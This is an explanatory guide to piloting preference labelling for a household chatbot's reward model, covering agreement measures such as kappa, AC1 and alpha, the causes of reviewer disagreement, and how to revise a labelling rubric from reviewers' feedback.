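Before it pays for 40,000 accuracy labels, the household company tries its rubric, scale and rulings on a small batch of comparisons. This pilot measures how often reviewers choose the same label and collects the cases where they don't. *Guidelines for the Annotation and Visualization of Legal Argumentation Structures* (2026), a manual for marking up Chinese court decisions, states that a pilot is meant to find unclear rules and disputed labels, not to produce usable data. The company should therefore expect to discard the pilot labels.

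### Designing the pilot

The company draws 200 comparisons at random from the 20,000 and adds 50 boundary cases, such as the variants of the light switch answer. Six of its 50 candidates take part. Three of the six label each comparison, so each reviewer labels 125 of the 250.

The random sample and the boundary cases need separate scores, because only the random sample resembles production. If random comparisons make up 80% of the pilot, and reviewers agree on 80% of them and 50% of the boundary cases, the combined agreement rate is 74%, which doesn't describe either set. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) reports separate results for 50 pairs of grammar corrections where language models had agreed and 50 where they had split. When the four human reviewers reached a consensus, it matched the models' choice 77.4% of the time in the first set and 57.9% in the second.

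Reviewers should work alone until they have submitted every label, because discussion can change the agreement rate a great deal. In OpenAI's 2020 study of summaries, researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% of those they had discussed. For *PrionNER* (2026), a dataset of medical abstracts, two people marked up 70 abstracts separately, and the researchers calculated agreement before the two settled their differences.

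Each label needs a written reason. On the savings question, one reviewer might choose B because A's total is $401 too low, and another because B is shorter. Only the first has followed the rubric, but without the reasons the company would count the two labels as agreement.

The labelling tool should also record how long each comparison takes. Reading two 200-word answers at 250 words a minute takes over a minute and a half, so a label entered after 20 seconds is probably a guess. The times also make the budget more accurate, since 40,000 labels take 2,000 hours at three minutes each and 4,000 hours at six.

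Finally, before it sees any results, the company should decide what level of agreement it will accept, because afterwards it will be tempted to accept whatever it got. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) describes a project in which researchers set a minimum of 0.7 on a chance-corrected measure of agreement before piloting their rubric on 30 conversations. One criterion fell short, and they tightened its wording.

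### How many comparisons to include

The margin of error for an agreement rate p, measured on n comparisons, is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). At 75% agreement, this gives:

| Comparisons | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 30 | ±15.5 points |
| 50 | ±12.0 points |
| 100 | ±8.5 points |
| 200 | ±6.0 points |
| 400 | ±4.2 points |

Halving the margin takes four times as many comparisons. With 100 comparisons, true agreement could be from about 66% to 84%. A rise from 70% to 80% in a second pilot on 100 new comparisons could still be due to chance alone, because the margin on the difference is about 12 points.

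Published pilots are often smaller. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (Ke, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes seven labelling projects, each of which began with ten reviewers labelling about 50 items. For *FigSIM* (2026), a dataset of memes about suicide, reviewers worked through two pilot rounds of 50 memes and wrote explanations, then labelled another 50 to measure agreement. Fifty items can expose a badly written rule, but they give only a rough estimate of agreement and may miss rarer problems. A gap in the rubric that affects one comparison in 50 would turn up about four times in the company's random sample of 200, but only about once in a sample of 50.

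### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the share of cases in which two reviewers gave the same label. With three reviewers per comparison, the company counts pairs of reviewers, so a unanimous comparison adds three matching pairs out of three and a two-to-one split adds one out of three.

Some of this agreement would happen by chance. Cohen's kappa and Gwet's AC1 both correct for it with the same formula, but estimate chance differently:

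corrected agreement = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

| Measure | How it works | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | Counts matching labels | Any project, alongside a corrected measure |
| Cohen's kappa | Estimates chance from how often each reviewer used each label | Two reviewers, unordered labels |
| Weighted kappa | Does the same, but penalises large differences more than small ones | Two reviewers, an ordered scale |
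| Krippendorff's alpha | Compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement between randomly paired labels | Any number of reviewers, any scale, missing labels |
| Gwet's AC1 | Makes a smaller correction when one label dominates | Very uneven labels, alongside kappa |

Fleiss' kappa, which Röttger and colleagues used for their Twitter posts, suits more than two reviewers.

The choice of measure can change the verdict on the same raw agreement. Suppose two reviewers label two batches of 100 comparisons.

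| | First batch | Second batch |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose A | 45 | 70 |
| Both choose B | 30 | 5 |
| Reviewer 1 chooses A, reviewer 2 chooses B | 15 | 15 |
| Reviewer 1 chooses B, reviewer 2 chooses A | 10 | 10 |
| **Raw agreement** | 75% | 75% |
| **Cohen's kappa** | 0.49 | 0.14 |
| **Krippendorff's alpha** | 0.49 | 0.14 |
| **Gwet's AC1** | 0.51 | 0.65 |

In the first batch, reviewer 1 chooses A 60 times and reviewer 2 chooses it 55 times. If they picked at random at those rates, both would choose A in 0.60 × 0.55 = 33% of comparisons and both would choose B in 0.40 × 0.45 = 18%. Chance agreement is 51%, and kappa is (0.75 − 0.51)/0.49 = 0.49.

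In the second batch, one reviewer chooses A 85 times and the other 80 times. Chance agreement rises to 68% + 3% = 71%, so the reviewers' actual agreement is only four percentage points above chance, and kappa is 0.04/0.29 = 0.14. With 100 comparisons, the margin of error is about ±0.17 for the first kappa and ±0.22 for the second.

AC1 estimates chance agreement from the average share of each label. With two labels, it is 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of A. For the first batch, π is 0.575 and chance agreement is 49%. For the second, π is 0.825 and chance agreement is 29%, which gives an AC1 of (0.75 − 0.29)/0.71 = 0.65. As one label's share approaches 100%, kappa's estimate of chance agreement rises towards 100%, while AC1's falls towards zero.

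Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, call kappa's behaviour a paradox and favour AC1. Gwet argues that chance agreement should never exceed 50%, according to *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1*. However, AC1 can be high even when reviewers aren't reading the answers. Two reviewers who ignore the answers and independently pick A nine times in ten will agree 82% of the time, with an expected kappa of 0 and an expected AC1 of 0.78.

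For preference labels, the meaning of a low kappa depends on what A stands for. If A is the answer on the left and the company shuffles the sides, choosing A at least 80% of the time suggests that reviewers favour the left, and the low kappa is a useful warning. If A is always the newer chatbot, the newer chatbot may simply be better. The kappa of 0.14 then reflects how rarely the reviewers agree on the exceptions. At least one of them chose B in 30 comparisons, but both chose it in only five.

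A reward model has to learn which of two answers wins, whichever chatbot wrote them. To measure agreement on the winner, the company can assign the letters at random before calculating kappa. Each letter then wins about half the time, so chance agreement is about 50% and both batches have a kappa of about 0.50.

The verbal labels for these measures can also mislead. A kappa from 0.41 to 0.60 is commonly called "moderate" and one from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, one pair of clinicians' diagnoses had a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757, so the same diagnoses would show "moderate" agreement by kappa and "substantial" agreement by AC1. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against applying kappa's labels to AC1 for this reason.

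### Agreement on an ordered scale

The household scale has five ordered points, from "A much better" to "B much better", so a mismatch can be small or large. The most common weighted kappa squares the distance between two labels:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared distance) / (average squared distance under random pairing)

Suppose two reviewers use a five-point scale and choose the same point on 60 of 100 comparisons. They are one point apart on 25, two points apart on 10, and four points apart on 5. The average squared distance is (25 × 1 + 10 × 4 + 5 × 16)/100 = 1.45. If each reviewer uses all five points equally often, pairing their ratings at random gives an average of 4, so weighted kappa is 1 − 1.45/4 = 0.64. Ordinary kappa counts all 40 mismatches equally and is 0.50. The five complete reversals account for more than half of the weighted disagreement.

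Squared distances don't quite match what matters in training. "A slightly better" and "B slightly better" are two steps apart, as are "A much better" and "no difference", but only the first disagreement reverses the winner. The company should count reversals separately. It should also report how often reviewers chose "could not check" or "better for different users", because those options aren't on the scale.

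For the pilot, the company could use Krippendorff's alpha with ordered distances, because only three of the six reviewers label each comparison. It should also break the results down by topic and criterion. *How to Correctly Make Mistakes* (Loginova and Keller, 2026) gives a similar breakdown by dataset and question for five people who judged videos of everyday tasks from five datasets. Alpha ranged from 0.69 to 0.92 for whether an action was a real mistake, and from 0.37 to 0.85 for how easy the mistake would be to miss. The first question, which was yes-or-no, had the higher alpha in four of the datasets but not the fifth, so a yes-or-no question doesn't guarantee better agreement.

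### What level of agreement is normal

People comparing two AI responses often agree about three times in four. The table shows some older results beside newer ones. In *TaP* (2025), people compared answers to 300 prompts and could declare a tie. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), three people judged 400 pairs from conversations about dementia care. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people chose the more persuasive of two arguments. The last two rows come from *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which analyses HelpSteer2 and MultiPref, a dataset with four labels per comparison.

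| Who compared what | Raw agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summaries, reviewer and researcher | 77% | about 0.54 |
| OpenAI summaries, two researchers | 73% | about 0.46 |
| InstructGPT outputs, two training reviewers | 72.6% | about 0.45 |
| *TaP*, answers to general prompts | nearly 80% | – |
| Dementia care conversations | – | 0.52 (Fleiss' kappa), 0.59 (alpha) |
| Persuasive arguments | 56% | 0.12 (alpha) |
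| MultiPref | – | 0.27 (weighted kappa) |
| HelpSteer2, disputed items kept | – | 0.39 (weighted kappa) |

The figures marked "about" are kappas calculated as twice the raw agreement minus one, which is correct if there are two options that each win half the time. They are only roughly comparable with the other rows. The weighted kappas also account for ties and strength of preference. A HelpSteer2 preference is the difference between two separate scores, so it contains the noise of both. Many projects publish higher figures because they calculate agreement after removing disputed items.

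Screening reviewers doesn't necessarily raise agreement. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired a second group of reviewers without giving them its screening test, and they agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened group.

People's consistency with themselves limits how often they can agree with others. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*'s three-day retest, participants preferred the same response as before 68% of the time overall. Ignoring ties, labels that each matched a person's settled preference 80% of the time would produce this rate, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Two people with identical preferences and that much noise would also agree only 68% of the time.

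Agreement also depends on the task. For each of their seven datasets, Ke and colleagues ran a pilot, answered reviewers' questions and revised the guideline, yet Fleiss' kappa ranged from 0.39 for a yes-or-no judgement about medical privacy to 0.84 for sorting billing records into 31 categories. They attribute the remaining disagreement to task difficulty, but a low kappa could equally come from a faulty rule that remained after the pilot.

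An agreement rate of 75% would therefore be ordinary for preference labels in general. The household company's accuracy reviewers should be able to do better, because they apply a written standard and can look up facts.

### Why reviewers disagreed in two public datasets

Zhang and colleagues studied individual labels in two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, to find out why reviewers disagree. MultiPref has about 10,000 comparisons, each with four reviewers. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000, each with three to five reviewers, and the researchers included disputed items that the public release leaves out. To turn HelpSteer2's scores into preferences, they counted a difference of one point as a slight preference and two or more as a strong one.

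Reviewers preferred different responses in 39% of MultiPref comparisons and 24% of HelpSteer2 comparisons, excluding those where all the labels were ties or slight preferences. In 11% of all MultiPref comparisons and 15% of all HelpSteer2 comparisons, some reviewers strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other.

These shares depend partly on the number of reviewers. If every reviewer independently picks the wrong answer 10% of the time, at least one will dissent in 27% of comparisons with three reviewers and 34% of those with four. Any two reviewers will agree 82% of the time in both cases. The household company should therefore compare pilots by agreement between pairs of reviewers, not by the share of comparisons with a dissent.

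The researchers read 100 of the selected comparisons from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement. Three of the researchers then classified another 50 from each, with a kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. Disagreement over a comparison can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause | What divided the reviewers | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
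| Underspecified task | Each response answers a different reasonable reading of the prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Paragraphs, lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Style, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much the user already knows | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Whether a safety concern justifies holding back | 16% | 0% |
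| Capabilities | Whether the model should say it can't do the task | 4% | 4% |
| Comply or refuse | One response helps and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refuse or refuse | Two ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes that some reviewers missed or thought minor | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than reviewers' mistakes. Differences in length, format and taste are common in the table, but responses also often differ in length when reviewers agree, so a difference in length doesn't prove that length caused the split. The researchers inferred the causes from the comparisons, where a reviewer who missed a false claim may look like one who prefers short answers. A written reason for each label would help the household company tell the two reviewers apart.

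Reward models recognised divided opinion poorly. The researchers trained several on each dataset and tested them on 500 comparisons held back from training. One type was trained to predict HelpSteer2's combined scores directly. The table shows the average gap between its scores for the two responses.

| Reviewers' labels | Gap in predicted scores |
|---|---|
| Agreed on a winner | 1.57 |
| Agreed on a tie | 0.86 |
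| Divided | 1.22 |
| Strongly divided | 1.34 |

When reviewers were strongly divided over two responses, the gap between the model's scores was 85% as large as when reviewers agreed on a winner. If the scores had reflected the disagreement, they would have been close together. A chatbot trained on them would learn to favour one side almost as strongly as if reviewers had agreed.

The researchers also tested whether a small gap could at least identify strongly divided comparisons. On a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, standard reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49. The researchers' own models, which predict a range of opinions for each response, scored between 0.58 and 0.65 and were about as accurate as the standard models at predicting individual choices. They would still miss many disputes or raise many false alarms.

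A language model acting as a judge named a winner about as often when reviewers disagreed (73.8% of MultiPref's divided comparisons) as when they agreed (73.1%). In WildBench, a benchmark that uses such a judge, the researchers found six underspecified prompts to which one model had replied by asking for clarification. That reply lost on five of the six. A company that leaves these cases to an automatic judge may penalise its chatbot for asking a sensible question.

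### From the cause to one of four actions

In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers about labelling problems. They distinguish five sources:

- **Error:** the reviewer did not follow the instructions.
- **Ambiguity:** the instructions do not settle the label.
- **Impossibility:** the item lacks the information needed.
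- **Subjectivity:** the label depends on personal values or beliefs.
- **Identity:** the wrong kind of person, or an AI, produced the label.

Different sources of disagreement need different remedies, and the wrong remedy can be unfair as well as useless. Harvey and colleagues cite research on managers who blamed all low agreement on reviewers' errors, then rejected large numbers of reviewers and refused to pay them. If the instructions were ambiguous, the replacement reviewers would have disagreed too.

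The household company can sort its disputed comparisons by which of four actions each one needs. It should read the reasons first, then look for patterns in the labels.

| Action | What the reasons say | Pattern in the labels | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reword the rubric | Reviewers read a rule differently, or find no rule that applies | Different reviewers split on the same topic | One reviewer calls a refusal to give a medicine dose safe; another calls it useless |
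| Retrain the reviewer | A reason contradicts a clear rule or overlooks a mistake | One reviewer dissents much more than the others | A reviewer picks the $7,000 savings answer because it shows its working |
| Repair or drop the item | Reviewers say that something is missing | Many "could not check" labels and long times | One answer stops in the middle of a sentence |
| Keep the disagreement | Both reasons are sound and follow the rubric | Reviewers make the same choice when they see the item again | One repair is cheaper and the other lasts longer |

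If a reviewer turns out to be wrong for the task, for example because they paste in a chatbot's opinion, the company needs to replace them rather than retrain them.

The same cause of disagreement can call for different actions in different parts of the project. An accuracy reviewer who chooses an answer because it is short needs more training, but if the users who judge tone disagree over length, that disagreement is a result to keep. Harvey and colleagues suggest better instructions to remedy subjectivity, which suits the accuracy labels but would spoil the tone labels.

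Underspecified questions are easy to mistake for broken items. Suppose a user asks why their boiler keeps losing pressure but doesn't name the model. Some reviewers prefer an answer that assumes a common model, and others prefer one that asks which model it is. Real users often leave out such details, and if the company added them to every question, the chatbot would have no examples from which to learn when to ask. The company should specify in the rubric when an answer may assume a fact and when it must ask, and drop only items with missing or damaged text.

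When reviewers disagree about a possible factual error, the company must check the facts before deciding who needs training, because the one reviewer who objects may be the only one who noticed the mistake.

One careless reviewer can sharply lower the average agreement in a small pilot. Suppose five of the six reviewers agree with one another 80% of the time, and the sixth picks at random and so agrees with each of them 50% of the time. Five of the 15 possible pairs include the sixth reviewer, so average agreement falls to (10 × 80% + 5 × 50%)/15 = 70%. If the company looked only at the average, it might rewrite a good rubric, so it should also calculate each reviewer's agreement with the others.

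Asking reviewers to judge some items twice helps separate noise from settled differences. The company could give each reviewer 20 of their disputed comparisons again a week later, without showing the earlier labels. If two reviewers repeat their choices and still disagree, they probably read the rubric differently or value different things. If they change their choices, the answers may be nearly equal or the reviewers may not be paying attention. A few changes mean little, given the 68% consistency reported in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. Harvey and colleagues cite a count in which only 56 of more than 80,000 papers on language processing reported such a check.

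Suppose reviewers split two to one on 60 of the 200 random comparisons, which amounts to 80% agreement between pairs of reviewers. After reading the reasons, the company sorts the 60 like this:

| Action | Comparisons | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the rubric | 24 | Half concern answers that refuse to give a dose |
| Retrain the reviewer | 14 | One reviewer is responsible for nine |
| Repair or drop the item | 8 | Five have an answer that is cut off |
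| Keep the disagreement | 14 | Most involve cost against durability |

The 24 comparisons in the first row are 12% of the sample. At that rate, unclear wording would affect about 2,400 of the 20,000 production comparisons, give or take 900. The company should fix the wording before retraining reviewers, because some who seem to ignore a rule may follow it once it is clear. The five cut-off answers suggest a fault in the software that collects responses, which an engineer should find before it spoils about 500 comparisons in production.

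## Revising the guidance from reviewers' feedback

In the household pilot, reviewers split on 24 of the 200 random comparisons because they read a rule differently or found no rule that applied. The company could retrain those reviewers, but *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) recommends rewriting the guidance where possible. Clearer guidance also helps everyone who joins the project later. However, new wording can cause new confusion and make older labels out of date.

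### One revision cycle

The company can turn its pilot results into a new version of the guidance in six steps:

1. Collect every written reason, question and flag in one log, with the item and the version of the guidance the reviewer was using.
2. Group the entries by clause, so that a dozen complaints about one sentence lead to one decision.
3. Have the editor of the guidance decide what each clause should mean, with a specialist's help on questions of fact, and write down the reason.
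4. Give the new text a number and a date, and list the kinds of item it affects.
5. Test it on comparisons that nobody has discussed.
6. Relabel the older items that the change affects.

Collecting questions is harder when reviewers work for a vendor and cannot contact the company. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (2025) describes a project with internal reviewers, who could talk to the researchers, and external reviewers, who could not. To work around this, the researchers used the internal group's comments to improve the external group's guidelines and video tutorials. They never heard from the external reviewers whether the new materials were better, so the household company should also ask its vendor to pass on questions word for word.

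Version numbers let the company tell which rule a reviewer was following. *Guidelines for the Annotation and Visualization of Legal Argumentation Structures* requires projects to be able to trace every label to a version of the guideline, and to record when each major rule change took effect and what it covered. Editors may add clarifications along the way if the existing data stay comparable. The household company could follow the same principle by issuing a new version number when a change might alter a label, and updating only the date when a change adds an example of a settled rule.

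A guideline can need changes even after careful piloting. *EvidenceOutcomes* (2025), a dataset of clinical trial abstracts, revised its guideline after batches of 10, 30 and 92 abstracts to produce version 1, then made three more changes after annotation ended. One of them told reviewers to mark the words "from baseline" only where the outcome also included a phrase such as "changes in". Starting with a small batch makes sense because ten items are enough to expose an obvious fault.

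How much to relabel depends on whether the company can find the affected items. In *Dual-Axis Policy Entailment*, Chang, Ang and Sun (2026) built a benchmark of 1,000 pairs of Chinese policy directives, labelled by what the later directive does to the earlier one. They later checked the labels against the principle that one prefecture cannot revise another prefecture's policy. A search found 94 pairs that crossed jurisdictions and 64 that software could not classify. They judged these 158 pairs by hand, found 60 labels to change, and avoided rereading the other 842.

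Broader changes can require a second pass over all the finished work. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) describes a project to relabel ImageNet, a standard collection of images for training and testing vision systems. The researchers expected earlier studies of ImageNet's faults to be enough for a reliable guideline, but questions in the group chat and each new set of control images exposed more edge cases, and the team changed class definitions and added attributes during the work. It then had reviewers go over the finished images again using the final guideline.

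### Why criteria change once people see real answers

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) calls this change criteria drift. In the study, nine people who build software with language models graded a model's output. The model had to pick up to three well-known entities out of each tweet and describe them. A tool turned the participants' criteria and grades into automatic checks. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw unexpected kinds of failure, and the same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had.

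Two participants, for example, began by failing any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to pass those in which most entities were proper nouns. One of them twice mentioned giving a bad grade only to stay consistent with earlier grades. In a preference project, such a label would reflect a criterion the reviewer no longer believed in.

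The participants needed criteria to grade, but they had to grade some examples before they could put those criteria into words. One participant, who had chosen criteria before grading, later said the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples before starting. The household company's staff therefore have good reason to label some comparisons themselves before they finish a draft.

Revising a criterion doesn't always improve it. Accepting "most" instead of "all" may correct a rule that was too strict, or it may lower the standard to what the model can do. Seeing outputs may also narrow reviewers' attention. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), when experts and lay users wrote criteria while reviewing outputs, some of their earlier themes became less common.

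Suppose the household chatbot nearly always warns users to "be careful with electricity" but doesn't tell them to turn off the power. After reading fifty such answers, reviewers may propose that any answer with a warning should count as safe. The editor should ask whether a user who follows the answer could still get a shock, because that risk doesn't depend on how often the chatbot makes the mistake. The editor can also try the proposed rule on answers written by an electrician, which would remind reviewers that an answer should say to turn off the power.

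Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would make criteria settle, because participants were adapting them to the outputs. They compare this to courts, which keep refining their standards as new cases arrive. The study had only nine participants, who worked for up to 40 minutes, so it cannot show how quickly the changes slow down. But if Shankar and colleagues are right, a project that waits until nobody wants to change anything may never start production, and questions that looked settled may reopen with a new version of the chatbot.

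### Asking reviewers to find the ambiguity

Reviewers can also search for unclear cases before production. *In Search of Ambiguity* (Pradhan, Schaekermann and Lease, 2021) tested a three-stage method. Online workers first looked for images that the instructions did not clearly cover and gave each type of problem a short name. The researchers then decided the correct labels for some of these images and added the images and labels to the instructions. Finally, other workers labelled a test set using the revised instructions.

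One question was "Is there a dog in this image?" In an early trial, a worker submitted a picture of a Chihuahua with the name "toy dog". The researchers had thought a toy dog was a plaything, and learned only then that the term also means a small breed. Another worker sent a photograph of a man, which looked like spam until the researchers recognised him as the television personality Dog the Bounty Hunter.

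Pradhan and colleagues compared five versions of the instructions on six tasks, with nine workers labelling each image. The last column covers a task in which the researchers wanted wolves and foxes to count as dogs, but not toys, statues or cartoons.

| Added to the question | Average accuracy, six tasks | Accuracy when wolves and foxes count |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72% | 70% |
| Random examples | 78% | 66% |
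| Ambiguous images, with the correct label | 86% | 90% |
| Names of the ambiguous types, with the correct label | 89% | 91% |
| Both images and names | 89% | 87% |

Examples of unclear cases helped more than random ones, and a name worked at least as well as a picture on average, perhaps because a name covers the whole type. Workers also applied the rulings to related cases. On the task in the last column, they judged 22% of stuffed toys correctly with random examples and 100% with ambiguous images, which included a robot dog marked "no" but no stuffed toy. So the company may not need a ruling for every variant.

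More labels would not have solved the problem. With random examples, accuracy on the ambiguous images in that task was 42%, and the majority answer from nine workers was wrong. But the test set contained many ambiguous images, so the gains would be smaller on ordinary data. The tasks were also much simpler than comparing two long answers.

The household company could ask each pilot reviewer to write a question and two answers that the rubric does not decide between, and to name the problem in a few words. Reviewers should see the cases others have already found. In the study, 14 of 15 workers who saw earlier examples submitted a valid case, compared with 9 of 15 who worked alone. But the number of distinct cases that would help in practice rose only from four to five, so a few reviewers may find most of what the method can offer.

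### Whether higher agreement means better guidance

After a revision, the company will want to see agreement rise. In HelpSteer2, agreement, measured by weighted kappa, rose for all five scores at two points in the project.

| Stage | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early labels | 0.465 | 0.472 | 0.169 | 0.293 | 0.342 |
| After changes during the project | 0.706 | 0.715 | 0.387 | 0.416 | 0.536 |
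| After dropping disputed items | 0.791 | 0.793 | 0.428 | 0.427 | 0.548 |

The rise from 0.706 to 0.791 came from filtering, since Wang and colleagues changed only which items they counted. They excluded both responses to a prompt if the helpfulness scores for either differed by more than two points, which removed about 10% of the samples. Agreement on helpfulness and correctness, which are closely related, rose by about 0.08, while agreement on complexity and verbosity, which have little to do with helpfulness, rose by only about 0.01.

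The earlier rise from 0.465 to 0.706 could have come from clarifying edge cases, removing unreliable reviewers, or keeping only the three labels that agreed most. At least two people checked each label. Filtering across all stages removed about half of the labels.

Selection can raise agreement all the way to 100%. The household pilot's reviewers split two to one on 60 of the 200 random comparisons and were unanimous on the rest. The company could raise their 80% agreement without changing a word of the rubric:

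| What the company counts | Agreement |
|---|---|
| All labels on all 200 comparisons | 80% |
| All labels, after dropping 20 of the split comparisons | 85% |
| All 200 comparisons, without the dissenting label in each split | 100% |

The clarifications in HelpSteer2 may still have helped. Agreement on verbosity rose from 0.342 to 0.536 during the project. Selecting labels by their helpfulness scores would explain little of that rise, because verbosity and helpfulness scores are almost unrelated. But the rise could also have come from removing careless reviewers, who would score every quality unreliably.

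HelpSteer3-Preference has an even higher weighted kappa of 0.890, which Wang and colleagues also calculated after filtering. Their rule allowed the three remaining labels for a comparison to span at most two points. Disagreement is greatest under this rule when two labels match and the third is two points away, which makes the average squared difference between labels 8/3, or 2.67. The published preferences have a standard deviation of 1.95, so two labels drawn at random from the whole dataset would have an average squared difference of at least about 2 × 1.95², or 7.6. Even if every comparison had the greatest disagreement allowed, weighted kappa would be at least 1 − 2.67/7.6, or about 0.65.

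Wang and colleagues credit the filtering, along with strict recruitment and quality control, for the high figure. Filtering can be a sensible way to prepare training data, but to judge a revision, the company should calculate agreement on every label it collected, including those from reviewers it later removed.

### When reviewers agree on a different rule

A revision can also raise agreement by changing what reviewers are judging. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) had two people label 120 conversations from tau2-bench, a test in which AI agents handle requests from airline and retail customers. At first, their judgments of whether the agent had complied with company policy matched on 65.0% of the conversations. Im had planned to allow one meeting and one relabelling if agreement was low. At the meeting, they decided to count an agent as compliant if the final outcome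 complied, even if the agent had corrected a mistake along the way. They then separately relabelled all 120 conversations.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 65.0% | 74.2% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.317 | 0.306 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.315 | 0.595 |

Under the new rule, the two people agreed on 11 more conversations, but kappa fell slightly. The rule was more lenient, so both chose "compliant" more often, which raised the chance agreement used to calculate kappa from 49% to 63%. AC1, which corrects less for chance in such cases, nearly doubled. These numbers don't show whether an agent that breaks a policy and then repairs the damage should count as compliant.

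Limiting the study to one revision was a useful precaution, because a team that keeps revising and retesting until it reaches a target may eventually pass by luck. The test would have been stronger on new conversations, though, because both people had already judged these 120.

Discussion also raises agreement, which reached about 95% on summaries that OpenAI's researchers had discussed. People who have discussed an item know what the others decided, but a new reviewer has only the written guidance. When the household company tests a revision, it should therefore include some people who missed the discussions.

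In the study of Chinese policy directives, a rule change made the existing gold labels unusable as a standard. The original annotators had been told to call a pair unrelated only if the subjects were clearly different, but the final guidance required related directives to belong to the same policy domain. Two experts judged 119 pairs and agreed with each other 88.2% of the time on whether the directives were related, but each agreed with the old labels only 43% to 45% of the time. If Chang and colleagues had used those labels as a qualification test, they would probably have rejected both experts.

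Chang and colleagues later trained two more people on the strict rule and gave them 30 pairs, many of them close to the boundary. The two agreed with each other on 25 pairs, but one matched the old gold labels on only 15 and the other on only 16. Chang and colleagues concluded that training had led people to apply the same rule but did not establish that the rule was right. When they recoded 173 pairs under the strict rule, they flagged 26 missing or conflicting cases instead of guessing the labels.

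Similar evidence comes from language models used as judges, though it may not carry over to people. Han and Kim found that clarifying the clauses behind disagreements made model judges agree more with each other on news summaries but brought them no closer to human experts. Rewriting an equal number of other clauses produced little of that gain, so disagreement did show where the judges read the rubric differently. Han and Kim recommend using disagreement to find unclear clauses, and human labels or the original instructions to decide what those clauses should mean.

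### When to stop revising

*Guidelines for the Creation of an Annotated Corpus* (2026) advises having the same experts label again after revising the guidelines, and reports that two rounds are usually enough. It recommends a kappa of at least 0.8 before finalising them. That is a demanding target for preference labels, since InstructGPT's training reviewers reached only about 0.45. A company that insisted on 0.8 might never stop revising, or might reach it only by filtering.

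The household company could instead base its rule on how much damage the remaining faults would do. Before the second test, it writes down three conditions for stopping:

- In 200 fresh random comparisons, no single clause causes more than two disputes.
- Reviewers match the specialists' answers at least as often as they did with the old text.
- No dispute about safety is left without a ruling.

Two disputes in 200 is 1%, which would mean about 200 of the 20,000 production comparisons. Relabelling those later, with two labels each at six minutes per label, would take 40 hours, while another test round with three labels on each of 200 comparisons would take 60 hours. So if a clause causes two or fewer disputes in the test, starting production and correcting the clause later if necessary takes less labelling time than testing again. The test can miss a larger problem, but a clause that causes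 disputes in 3% of comparisons would pass only about 6% of the time.

The company also limits revision to three rounds. If a clause still fails after that, reviewers probably cannot apply it consistently, and the company should send the items it covers to a specialist.

### One revision in the household project

Of the 24 pilot comparisons that needed new wording, 12 were about refusals to give a dose. In one, a parent asks how much ibuprofen to give a seven-year-old with a fever. Response A gives the leaflet's dose for that age and the daily limit. Response B says only that it cannot advise on medicines and that the parent should ask a pharmacist.

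The reasons in the log show that reviewers read "safe" in two ways. Some chose B because any advice about doses could injure someone. Others chose A because the dose was correct and B left the parent with nothing to do. Version 1.0 of the rubric supports both readings, because it defines a safe answer as one that would not injure anyone and gives no example about medicine.

The product team decides that the chatbot should answer such questions, which is a choice about how much risk to accept. A nurse then lists the conditions under which a dose is safe, and the editor adds this to version 1.1:

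> For over-the-counter medicines, a dose is **safe** if it matches the leaflet's dose for the person's age and the answer gives the daily limit. It is unsafe if the answer guesses a child's age, or ignores a pregnancy, an illness or another medicine that the user mentioned. Refusing to give a dose is safe, but less useful than giving a safe one.

Under this text, A wins because both answers are safe and A is more useful. If the parent had mentioned that the child has asthma, which ibuprofen can make worse, and A had ignored it, A would be unsafe and B would win.

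To test the change, the company recruits six candidates who took no part in the pilot. Three read version 1.0 and three read version 1.1, and all six label the same 50 new questions about doses. The nurse labels the questions separately. Because both groups see the same questions and neither has heard the discussions, differences between their labels should mostly reflect the change in the text.

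| On 50 new dose questions | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between pairs of reviewers | 58% | 82% |
| Agreement with the nurse | 64% | 88% |

Each group has only three people, so part of the gap could come from differences between individuals. The editor therefore also reads the reviewers' reasons, which show that the version 1.1 group checked the leaflet and the daily limit. If reviewers had agreed more with each other but no more with the nurse, they would all have learned the same wrong reading from the new text.

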